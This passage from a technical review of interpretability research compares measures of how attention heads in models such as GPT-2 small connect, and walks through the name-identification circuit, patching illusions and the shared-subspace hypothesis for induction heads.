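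If we set every head's singular values to 1, the projection kernel (PK) and the composition score (C) are related by PK = (64 C)². The two measures therefore differ only when heads use some directions more than others. Suppose a writer and a reader use the same plane, and the writer has 90% of its squared weight on one axis and 10% on the other. If the reader's weight is split the same way, C² is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the reader's split is reversed, C² is 0.18. The projection kernel is 2 in both cases.

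Yamagiwa and colleagues see it as an advantage that the projection kernel ignores the size of singular values. They found that standard ways of preprocessing the weights change the composition score substantially, and a few directions with large singular values can dominate that score. But the projection kernel counts a direction that a head barely uses as much as the head's main one. It also compares the writer's W_O with the reader's W_K without including W_Q, so it counts key directions that no query matches.

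In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel distinguished related pairs of heads more clearly than the composition score did. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two strongest previous-token heads with the strongest induction heads. The projection kernel was large when either previous-token head was paired with the top induction head, and small for every other pair. The composition score was large for only one of those two pairs and gave relatively higher values to many unrelated pairs.

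In GPT-2 small, the two measures rank all pairs of heads similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But the rankings differ for the pairs that matter most. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations are −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values.

Yamagiwa and colleagues drew a wiring diagram of GPT-2 small from the 20 highest projection kernels for each kind of connection (query, key and value). The query connections include one from the inhibition head L8H10 to a mover head, and the key connections include several from the previous-token heads L4H11 and L5H6 to induction heads. Both match earlier experimental findings. The value connections were hard to interpret because only one of them joined two heads with known functions. When they drew the diagram with composition scores instead, it had more early heads with no known function and fewer connections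 between previous-token heads and induction heads.

To compare the measures more systematically, they ranked all pairs of heads and checked how early the ranking reached heads with known functions, most of which come from the name task. The result is an area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the known heads come first. They also tested a simplified composition score that uses only the two matrices that meet at the stream, such as W_O and W_K. The averages over queries, keys and values were:

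| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |

In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads had known functions, so a random ranking would score about 0.25, and the composition score does only slightly better. The simplified score makes it possible to separate two sources of the projection kernel's lead, dropping each head's other matrix and ignoring the singular values. Dropping the other matrix accounts for less than a third of the lead in GPT-2 small but about two thirds in BLOOM.

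This test favours the projection kernel, but it is indirect. A measure scores well if it ranks pairs containing known heads highly, whether or not the two heads in a pair interact. Heads that matter for other tasks count as errors. The projection kernel also did worse on value connections in GPT-2 small, where it scored 0.289 and two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity scored 0.409 and 0.428.

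The projection kernel also misses known connections. In the name circuit, duplicate-token and induction heads influence the keys of inhibition heads, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found only small overlaps for these connections, which don't appear even in the top 30. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that feed a given head in 100 cases from the same task. For the keys of inhibition heads, it finds duplicate-token heads in 91% of cases, with a median rank of 4, and induction heads in 93%, with a median rank of 5. A connection that uses only one or two directions adds at most 2 to a projection kernel whose chance level is 5.3, so narrow channels are hard to detect with this measure too.

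### A census of seven models

Wang computed composition scores for every pair of heads in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The calculation takes little compute because the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix M is the trace of MᵀM, and moving the last matrix in a product to the front doesn't change the trace. This reordering, which Elhage and colleagues' code misapplied, is exact here and replaces most products of 768 × 768 matrices with products of 64 × 64 ones. The full map of GPT-2 small, which also includes the neurons, takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

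The table gives the percentages of head pairs that lie at least two standard deviations above and below chance:

| Model | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
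| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70% to 89% of each model's head pairs are far from chance. In models with random weights, only 2% to 3% lie beyond two standard deviations on either side, so training produces the pattern.

Wang calls a pair of heads avoidant if it lies at least two standard deviations below chance, which means the heads' subspaces are closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. For V-composition, avoidant pairs outnumber strongly coupled ones in every model. This fits the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, where V-composition played little part. Avoidance would also reduce interference, since a head's values would pick up less of what unrelated heads have written. Wang leaves open why avoidance is so common for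 values in particular.

Most avoidant heads still overlap, though less than random heads would, even when their scores are far from chance. In the pair discussed earlier, complete separation would put C² 36 standard deviations below chance. If that is typical, the median avoidant V-composition pair in GPT-2 small, at 10 standard deviations below, has a C² only about 28% lower than chance.

Random rotation is also a weak standard for identifying connections. It assumes that heads use all directions of the stream equally, but many heads in a trained model rely on some of the same directions. By this standard, 47% of pairs in GPT-2 small lie above chance. Wang therefore selected connections with a second test, which compares each pair only with pairs that have the same kind of composition and are the same number of layers apart. The test keeps outliers, using a threshold chosen so that at most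 5% of them should be false positives. It kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small.

The selected connections span a median of five layers, versus four for all possible pairs. Of the pairs in adjacent layers, 6.4% have at least one selected connection, compared with 11% to 14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. Outliers are therefore more common at long range, but long-range connections are not necessarily stronger, because the test compares each pair only with others at the same distance.

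The result may also depend on the measure. Yamagiwa and colleagues noticed the same tendency for the composition score to favour widely separated heads, including V-composition between layers 1 and 11. They saw this as a drawback because it obscures how information moves from layer to layer. We can't tell whether the score exaggerates these long connections without testing whether the model uses them.

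The census recovers the induction circuit without prior knowledge of which heads form it. Wang identified five induction heads in GPT-2 small by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. For all five, the earlier head with the highest K-composition score was L4H11, the previous-token head that also appears in Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagram. Merullo and colleagues found no outlier among this head's individual parts, so the whole-matrix score detected a connection that splitting the matrix into single directions missed. This supports the idea that the circuit uses many directions, none of them dominant. No single measure finds both this connection and the narrow ones in the name circuit.

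Wang also grouped the selected connections into communities of heads and tested one community by ablation. The result is relevant to whether many heads share one subspace.

### Rotary models

Everything so far treats a head's QK matrix as fixed. In most current models it isn't, because rotary position embeddings turn each pair of numbers in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) gives the score as

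```
qᵀ M_(n−m) k
```

where M_(n−m) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The matrix in the middle of the attention score is therefore W_Qᵀ M_(n−m) W_K, which is different at every distance. As *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) points out, the plain product W_Qᵀ W_K is only the version for distance zero.

How much this matters depends on how fast a pair of numbers rotates. If a pair turns by one radian (57°) per token, it has turned by 172° after three tokens, and a match that would add 1 to the score at distance zero instead subtracts 0.99. A pair that turns by a thousandth of a radian per token contributes almost the same amount at any distance up to a hundred tokens, so the plain matrix describes it well. An induction head has to match tokens at many distances, which should favour the slow pairs.

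Previous-token heads are harder to read from the weights. At distance Δ, a pair of dimensions that rotates by θ per token contributes a cos(θΔ) + b sin(θΔ) to the score, where a and b depend on the two tokens' vectors. The plain matrix gives the score at distance zero, where the sine is 0, so it contains only a. If b is zero and a is positive, the contribution is largest at distance zero, which would make the head attend to the current token. Moving the peak back by one token requires the sine term, which the plain matrix leaves out. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) separates the cosine and sine terms for every frequency. In three rotary models, heads that attended more to the previous token also relied more on the sine term, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.53.

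Rotary encoding affects only some of these measures. A head rotates its keys after W_K projects the residual stream, so the rotated keys still depend on the same subspace of the stream. The projection kernel between one head's output and another's keys is therefore the same at every distance. V-composition scores don't change either, because rotary encoding leaves the OV matrix unchanged, as *RoVE* (2026) notes. Q- and K-composition scores can change with distance because they combine W_Q with W_K. The V-composition results for the Pythia models in Wang's census therefore stand, but the Q- and K-composition results strictly apply only at distance zero. The error may be modest, because Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions.

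*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* gives some evidence that the SVD also remains useful in rotary models. In a preliminary study of a small rotary model, the singular vectors of the plain matrix lined up with position-independent features about as well as they did without rotation.

Franco and colleagues avoid the approximation by moving the rotation from the matrix to the stream vectors. They transform each token's vector according to its position, so that one fixed QK matrix per head gives the exact attention score. This works for any head whose matrices have full rank, and it also handles models that add constant terms to queries and keys. But because the transformed vectors depend on each token's position, the method needs an actual text.

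Connections are also harder to read from the weights when heads share keys and values, which many recent models do to save memory. Heads that share them have identical projection kernels for K- and V-composition, as Yamagiwa and colleagues found in Qwen2, so the measure can't show which of these heads reads an earlier head's output through its keys or values.

### Possible connections and actual ones

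A high score shows that one head's output could affect another head. Wang describes the census as a map of potential connectivity, not traffic, and a channel in the weights may carry no information for several reasons.

The earlier head may rarely write along the shared direction. A singular value measures how much a head amplifies its input along a direction, but if the vectors the head attends to have no component in that direction, it writes nothing along the corresponding output direction. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes the conditions for a single head to pass information between two tokens. The two tokens must together activate a matching pair of directions in the QK matrix, and the attended token must also activate a reading direction of the OV matrix. All the corresponding singular values must be large enough.

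Softmax can also cancel an effect. If an earlier head writes the same vector at every position, a later head may read it strongly in its keys and still attend exactly as before, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. A composition score can't detect this because it doesn't compare positions.

For neurons, there is some evidence that the model uses the connections found in its weights. Each neuron reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so the composition score between two neurons is the absolute cosine between the direction the earlier one writes and the direction the later one reads. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers. Wang calculates that if their directions were random, we would expect 0.07 pairs with a cosine above 0.23, but the model has 78,861. In the 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5,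 the two neurons' activity on ordinary text had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. We would expect this if one neuron drove the other, but two neurons that respond to the same input would also be correlated.

Franco and colleagues directly measure the signals that attention heads receive from earlier components, using the SVD of each head's QK matrix to define the candidate directions. When a head attends from one token to another, the query's vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, and the QK matrix is a sum of rank-one parts. Multiplying out the two sums splits the attention score into one contribution for each combination of a component and a direction. The method ranks these contributions by their effect on the attention after softmax, then removes them one at a time, starting with the largest, until the attention falls below a threshold.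 The removed contributions are the signals behind that attention. The same procedure works for the key, and repeating it for the components that sent the signals traces a circuit back through the model.

Only a small share of the possible connections was active at once. On the name task, the average circuit in GPT-2 small had 154 connections between components at particular tokens, compared with 639 under an earlier version of the method that ignored softmax. In Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used a single direction of the QK matrix.

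The circuits also varied with the wording of the sentence. In GPT-2 small, the same heads received different signals when the order of the names changed. In Pythia-160M, the circuits were more sensitive to smaller changes in wording. A score computed from the weights gives each pair of heads the same value whatever the text, so it can't show these differences.

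## Can one head steer another through one or two directions?

Some of the narrow connections that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's weights belong to the circuit for indirect object identification. Researchers already knew from experiments what its heads do, so they could change a single direction and check whether a later head's attention changed as expected.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

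The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, and it gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of them. The average logit difference, which is the gap between the two names' scores just before the final softmax, was 3.56. A gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

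The researchers traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. The main chain has three steps:

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | a sign that the name is repeated, and where |
| Inhibition heads | the final "to" | the second "John" | a signal that enters the mover heads' queries |
| Mover heads | the final "to" | "Mary" | the name they attend to |

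Wang and colleagues found this chain by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement reached only the later components they had chosen, without passing through other heads. When they chose the mover heads' queries, replacing the output of any one of four heads lowered the logit difference. These are the inhibition heads: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10.

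The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The duplicate-token heads' output enters the inhibition heads' values (V-composition), and the inhibition heads' output enters the mover heads' queries (Q-composition). The circuit also detects the repetition through induction heads, which use K-composition.

The model also has backup mover heads, which start copying the name only when the usual mover heads are missing. Ablating a head can therefore make it look less important than it is if we measure only the model's final answer.

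### One direction with two ends

Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the attention of one mover head, L9H9. Their inhibition score is the head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to the correct name, −1 if it all goes to that first mention, and 0 if the two get equal shares.

The researchers then took one inhibition head at a time and deleted its rank-one part that composes most strongly with L9H9. This generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but deleting L7H3's part had little effect.

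These drops are modest, but the four heads all contribute to the effect. In another test, the researchers kept only the best-connected part of each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so these four directions preserved a little under half of the effect. When the researchers instead kept the part with the largest singular value, which is the direction each head amplifies most, the score was only 0.04, so that direction is not the one that steers L9H9.

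A rank-one part can write only multiples of a single vector. To test the effect of different multiples, the researchers replaced the entire output of L8H10 with a chosen multiple of its vector in 100 sentences where the correct name came first and 100 where it came second. Negative multiples made L9H9 avoid the first name, and positive multiples made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The replacement removed everything L8H10 had read from the sentence, so the vector could not have carried the names themselves. Its sign seems to encode whether to avoid the first or second name. Random heads and directions with other functions did not have this effect.

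The two directions that carry the signal from L3H0, a duplicate-token head, separated repeated tokens from new ones in sequences of random tokens. Adding a combination of these directions to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, changed which name L9H9 attended to less.

A strong connection in the weights does not always give this much control. L8H3 is the head most strongly connected to L9H9. After a phrase like "I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to a suitable earlier noun such as "book", compared with 5% for an unsuitable noun. But adding a large multiple of L8H3's main direction to the stream raised L9H9's attention to the word L8H3 had selected only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples.

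### From two names to a list

In ordinary text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. Merullo and colleagues therefore built a task with more than two candidates. Each prompt lists some items to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing item. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

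Changing a single direction could make L9H9 attend to the first or last item, but not reliably to those in between. The geometry of a single direction may explain this. Suppose three items have keys of −1, 0 and 1 along the direction, and the query's signal has strength α. The items' scores are then −α, 0 and α. A positive α favours the last item and a negative α favours the first, but no value favours the middle one.

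With two directions, the keys can lie on a circle, and a signal that points at one of them gives that item the highest score. If three keys of length 1 are evenly spaced, a signal of length 1 gives the chosen item a score of 1 and the others −0.5. With ten keys, the chosen item still scores 1, but its two neighbours each score 0.81. A third direction leaves more room between keys, but they still get crowded as the number of items grows.

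The researchers varied three directions from the inhibition heads together, leaving out L7H3 because it had mattered least. They tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 along each direction and recorded which item L9H9 attended to most. Each item occupied one wedge of the space. The wedges became thinner as the list grew and began to break up at about nine or ten items.

They then set the three directions by hand to the region for the correct item. Accuracy on three-item lists rose from 64% to 86%. On eight-item lists it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-item lists.

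The improvement shows that some of the errors come from a badly set signal, since L9H9 can often find the right item when the signal is correct. It doesn't show that the model could do equally well without help, because the intervention used the position of the correct answer, which the model normally has to work out for itself. The remaining errors on longer lists are consistent with the channel having limited capacity, although other components could also cause them. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also got worse as the lists grew, but more slowly. Merullo and colleagues did not determine whether those models use the same mechanism.

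### The subspace illusion

Changing a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They studied activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state on one input with the same part from another input.

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

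Suppose we run this network on 3, which gives the hidden values (3, 0, 3). We then patch the direction (1, 1, 0) using a run on 5, whose hidden values are (5, 0, 5). Matching the second run's projection onto that direction changes the hidden values to (4, 1, 3). The output is now 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as the network's output on 5. The patch achieves this without changing the third value, by using the variation in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second one.

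Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small's name circuit. They searched for a direction in the layer-8 MLP that would make the model choose the wrong name when they patched it between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. This MLP lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads but contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on its output.

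They measured two things. One was the percentage fall in the logit difference, where 100% means that the two names are tied on average and more than 100% means that the wrong name is ahead. The other was interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
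| The best direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the mover heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, whereas the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its own. The researchers even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

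In the three-value network, which path counts as real and which as dormant depends on the coordinates we choose. Makelov and colleagues point out that we can rotate the hidden values so that the illusory direction takes the place of the third value. But in the transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. The researchers therefore consider it implausible that almost every MLP between two communicating heads really carries the signal.

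Merullo and colleagues responded by patching the subspaces of their inhibition channel, which reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and gave an interchange accuracy of 35%. They compared these results with a baseline of −8% and 0%, and with 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that Makelov and colleagues had calculated from the mover heads' attention scores. But the baseline comes from patching the whole MLP layer. The illusory direction is a harder comparison, at 46.7% and 4.2%, and the inhibition channel still exceeds it by a wide margin.

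A large effect can't rule out the illusion, though, since the patch in the three-value network worked perfectly. A better test is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and see whether the effect remains. Merullo and colleagues instead argued against the illusion by citing the size of the effect.

There are still good reasons to think the inhibition channel is real. Its directions come from the heads' weights rather than from a search for whatever changes the answer, and L9H9's QK matrix reads them strongly. The best support is the residual-stream direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' test. It carries the same kind of information about the order of the names, and the inhibition heads write to it. No path can go around the patch, because everything that earlier layers pass on at the final position is in the residual stream at that point.

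### Signals on actual sentences

Merullo and colleagues selected directions by hand and kept them the same for every sentence. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead let each sentence determine which directions matter. They apply the SVD to a head's QK matrix, which splits the attention score between positions i and j into separate terms:

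```
score = sum over k of   σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)
```

Here u_k and v_k are the k-th pair of singular directions and σ_k is their singular value. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Suppose only six are non-zero: 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, for a score of 14. The method treats the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, which here is 2, 1, −1 and −3. The remaining terms, 9 and 6, add up to 15, close to the full score, and their two pairs of directions are the signal.

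On 256 sentences from the name task, when a head put most of its attention on one token, it typically used 20 or fewer of its 64 terms, often just two or three. Results were similar on unrelated text. The inhibition head L8H6 used about the same six terms each time. The duplicate-token head L3H0 used many more, as we would expect for a head that compares the full identities of two tokens. The previous-token head L4H11 mainly used one term to find the preceding position, but this count doesn't cover how it writes that token's identity.

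These terms are large because the stream vectors line up with those directions, not just because the singular values are large. Franco and Crovella suggest that training could produce this alignment, because a rank-one matrix of fixed size gives two vectors the highest score when its directions match theirs. However, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* notes that because singular directions are perpendicular, several features can each line up with their own direction only if the features are nearly perpendicular too.

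To trace a signal back, Franco and Crovella project each earlier head's output onto the signal directions and keep the smallest group of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total. When they used all 64 directions for the mover heads L9H9 and L10H0, many unrelated heads appeared to contribute. With only the signal directions, L8H6 stood out for both, and L7H3 and L7H9 also stood out for L9H9. In the full trace, 52% of the heads on the most frequent connections were in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and these shared heads made up 69% of that circuit.

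The trace also reached the mover heads' keys. Wang and colleagues had focused on the queries because they expected the correct name's keys to contain little task-specific information. Franco and Crovella found that earlier heads, some of them very early in the model, also add signals at the correct name. This makes sense, because a query that means "avoid the first name" can work only if the keys distinguish the first name from the second. The steering would then depend on the attention-score term that combines Q- and K-composition.

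To check that the model uses these signals, the researchers subtracted them from the stream or added a second copy. Subtracting a signal reduced the logit difference for almost all the connections they tested, and adding one increased it. The edits typically changed the stream vector's length by less than 1%, and the edited vector's cosine with the original was generally above 0.999, so the effects are unlikely to come from a large general disturbance.

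*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) develops this into a method for finding the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. The method looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace without which the attention would not have occurred, as the authors explain in their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* To keep the calculation linear, they use relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Like softmax, relative attention doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount.

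But the average can be misleading. If the chosen token scores 5 and two others score 5 and −5, its relative attention is 5. Lowering the last score to −15 doubles the relative attention to 10, but the chosen token still gets about half the actual attention. Franco and colleagues later replaced this measure with the actual softmax weights, which removed many spurious connections.

They used the newer method to compare the signals L9H9 received when the correct name came first and when it came second. At the final position, their cosine similarity was negative, meaning the signals pointed partly in opposite directions. This fits the results of Merullo and colleagues, where the sign of the signal determined which name L9H9 avoided.

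But the circuit used somewhat different signals depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the correct name, "Kelly", comes second, four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". L8H6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to". When the correct name came first, the circuit relied on more general signals about sentence structure. These descriptions are only suggestive because a language model both wrote and judged them.

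The signals also depend partly on the language. Franco and colleagues compared circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits shared many components across languages and grouped first by the order of the names. Within each order, they grouped by language because some of the signals differed.

A single mover head can perform several functions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (*Beyond Components*, 2025) trained a mask to keep as few singular directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. Only a small share of the directions in the mover heads mattered for the name task, and different directions had distinct but overlapping functions. An inhibition signal may therefore affect only part of what a mover head does.

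### How little the task requires

Small models trained only on this task show that the task doesn't require one head to steer another. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reduces each sentence to six tokens, with the two names and the repeated name always in the same three places. With only six possible names, there are 60 possible sequences. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or normalisation.

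A model with one layer and one head could not distinguish the correct name and gave each name about half of the probability. With two heads in that layer, and no more parameters than before, the model solved the task perfectly. Because the positions are fixed, simple arithmetic is enough. Adding the two names in the opening and subtracting the name that follows leaves only the unrepeated one. The trained model worked similarly, with one head writing approximately the sum of the two names and the other writing approximately the correct name minus the repeated one. Adding these outputs mostly cancelled the repeated name.

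The two-layer model used composition and depended far more on the query and value paths than on the key path. The paper's abstract, however, attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys.

To ablate a path, the researcher subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. This probably pushed the second head towards wrong answers as well as removing information, because accuracy without the query path fell to zero, whereas a model guessing between the two names would be right about half the time. The order of the paths by importance is therefore more trustworthy than the size of each drop in accuracy.

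The one-layer solution may also depend on the fixed positions, since the study did not test other sequence lengths or sentence structures. GPT-2 small has to find names wherever they occur and uses the same heads for other kinds of text, which may explain why its circuit is much larger.

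## Do many heads share one subspace?

Trained models usually have several previous-token heads and several induction heads, often in different layers. Each pair could have its own subspace, so that an induction head reads the labels of only one previous-token head. Or all the previous-token heads could write to one subspace that every induction head reads, so that any previous-token head could supply the label.

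### The common bridge hypothesis

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, propose the second arrangement. According to their common bridge representation hypothesis, when a task requires composition, the relevant earlier heads store their results in one low-dimensional subspace, and the relevant later heads read from that same subspace. In the ideal case, every earlier head j and later head k satisfy

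```
V = span(W_OV(j)) = span(W_QK(k)ᵀ)
```

V is the bridge subspace. The span of a matrix is the set of all its possible outputs, so the span of W_OV(j) is everything head j can write. Transposing W_QK swaps its query and key sides, so the span of the transpose contains the key directions that affect head k's attention.

The five-token example satisfies this equation exactly, with the previous-type block as V. Song and colleagues don't expect trained models to do so. In GPT-2 small, a head's matrices can have rank 64, but the bridge the researchers estimate has 50 dimensions, so in practice the hypothesis concerns the directions that heads use most.

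Sharing a subspace is not enough, because the heads must also use the same code within it. Suppose one previous-token head labels "Harry" as (1, 0) and "Potter" as (0, 1), while another does the opposite. Both write the same plane, so the equation holds, but an induction head that looks for (1, 0) would find "Potter" in the second head's labels. A more detailed version of the hypothesis rules this out:

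```
W_OV(j) = B Uᵀ + noise
W_QK(k) = U Bᵀ + noise
```

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace holding token identity, and the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the bridge. Every earlier head maps U to B in the same way, and every later head maps B back to U. Without the noise, the product W_QK(k) W_OV(j) is U Bᵀ B Uᵀ = U Uᵀ, which gives identical tokens a high score, as the induction circuit requires.

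To find pairs of heads that work like this, Song and colleagues use a diagonal score. They take the average diagonal entry of W_QK W_OV, subtract the average of all its entries, and divide by the standard deviation of all its entries. In a wide stream, this is close to the trace of the product divided by its Frobenius norm. The diagonal score would be about zero if the two heads used opposite codes, whereas a composition score would still be high. A perfect match in r directions scores about √r, or roughly 7 for 50 directions. The researchers kept pairs that scored at least 2.3, which is about the score of a perfect match in five or six directions.

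Their list for GPT-2 small includes the previous-token head L9H3, although none of the ten listed induction heads is in a later layer. Its output therefore cannot reach any of them, yet it apparently matches their keys. A private channel between heads in this order would be useless, but a code shared by many heads could produce the match as a by-product.

### Exchanging matrices between heads

Song and colleagues tested the hypothesis on ten pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to models with about 9 billion parameters. They repeated a block of random tokens three times and measured how well each model predicted the third copy. Shuffling the QK matrices among the induction heads reduced the probability of the correct tokens only mildly, while replacing them with QK matrices from random other heads reduced it much more. The OV matrices of the previous-token heads showed the same pattern.

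Heads that communicate through private channels can also pass this test, so it is weaker evidence for a shared subspace than it first appears. Suppose previous-token head A writes a label that only induction head C reads, while B writes one that only D reads. If we exchange the QK matrices of C and D, C matches on B's label and D matches on A's, so both still attend to the right position. If we instead exchange the OV matrices of A and B, the same two labels are still written, because both heads attend to the previous token. In both cases, each label must be written before the layer of the head that reads it.

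That condition matters somewhat because the ten induction heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 5 to 9, so a shuffle can move a QK matrix to an earlier layer, before a private label would be available. The mild loss suggests that early layers already supply labels that most of the matrices can read.

The design of some models also makes the test easier to pass. In Mistral-7B, heads share keys in groups of four. Its six listed induction heads belong to just two groups, so they use only two key matrices. Falcon-7B has only one listed previous-token head, so there are no OV matrices to exchange. The test is harder to pass in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, where every head has its own keys.

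### Keeping only fifty dimensions

A second experiment restricts what the keys can read. Song and colleagues stacked the QK matrices of the selected induction heads and used the SVD to find the key directions that carry the most weight overall. They took the top 50 in GPT-2 small and about 5% of the stream's width in the other models. They then edited a quarter of all heads, choosing those with the highest induction scores, in one of two ways:

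```
keep:     W_QK  →  W_QK B Bᵀ
remove:   W_QK  →  W_QK (I − B Bᵀ)
```

The columns of B are now the directions the researchers found. The first edit lets the keys of these heads read only the bridge subspace, and the second lets them read everything except the bridge. Their queries and values still read the whole stream. Copying accuracy fell mildly when the researchers kept only the bridge and heavily when they removed it. They report similar results for three other tasks, including indirect object identification.

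Removing these directions is expected to cause damage because they are, by construction, the ones that the induction heads' keys use most. Their removal would prevent matches whether or not the previous-token heads share a subspace.

The success of the other edit is more informative. Ten heads with 64 key dimensions each have 640 in total. If their key subspaces were unrelated and they used every direction equally, 50 dimensions could hold only about 8% of their squared weight. A shared bridge would explain why 50 dimensions are enough.

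But copying might also survive because one or two heads still work. Heads with larger QK matrices have more influence on which directions rank highest, so the 50 dimensions could come mostly from a few of these heads. This is a greater concern in models such as Llama 2 7B, where the researchers kept 200 dimensions and each head has only 128 for its keys. Those 200 dimensions could hold one head's entire key subspace and more than half of another's. To rule this out, we would need to check whether each induction head still attends to the right token after the edit, not only whether the model still copies.

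### Prompts with unfamiliar symbols

Random tokens are an artificial test, so Song and colleagues also checked which language tasks depend on induction heads. They removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores by setting their attention to zero, and compared this with removing 50 random heads. One task was indirect object identification, tested both with ordinary names and with symbols in their place, as in "Then, &^ and #$ went to the station." Another gave examples of objects with their categories (sport, plant or animal) and asked for the category of a new object. A second version of this task replaced the category names with arbitrary symbols.

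Removing the induction heads significantly reduced accuracy on the prompts with symbols but had little effect on ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that models can rely on memorised facts for familiar prompts but must combine those facts with copying when the symbols are new.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, offer evidence for another possible explanation. They distinguish token-level induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept-level ones, which work in parallel and copy whole words and their meanings. Models without their token-level heads paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Concept-level heads could therefore still handle "Anna" or "animal" when the token-level heads are missing, but would be of little use for "&^". The two routes carry different information, which also limits how widely one bridge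 could be shared.

Grade-school math problems gave a less clear contrast. The models saw ten worked examples before each problem. The researchers made the altered problems from 12 templates, with new numbers and with symbols as names. They had chosen the originals from problems that Llama 2 7B answered correctly, which helps explain why accuracy was higher on the altered set:

| Model | Heads removed | Problems | Intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
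|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | Ordinary | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | With symbols | 29% | 8% | 16% |
| Llama 2 70B | 250 | Ordinary | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B | 250 | With symbols | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 250 | Ordinary | 89% | 51% | 87% |
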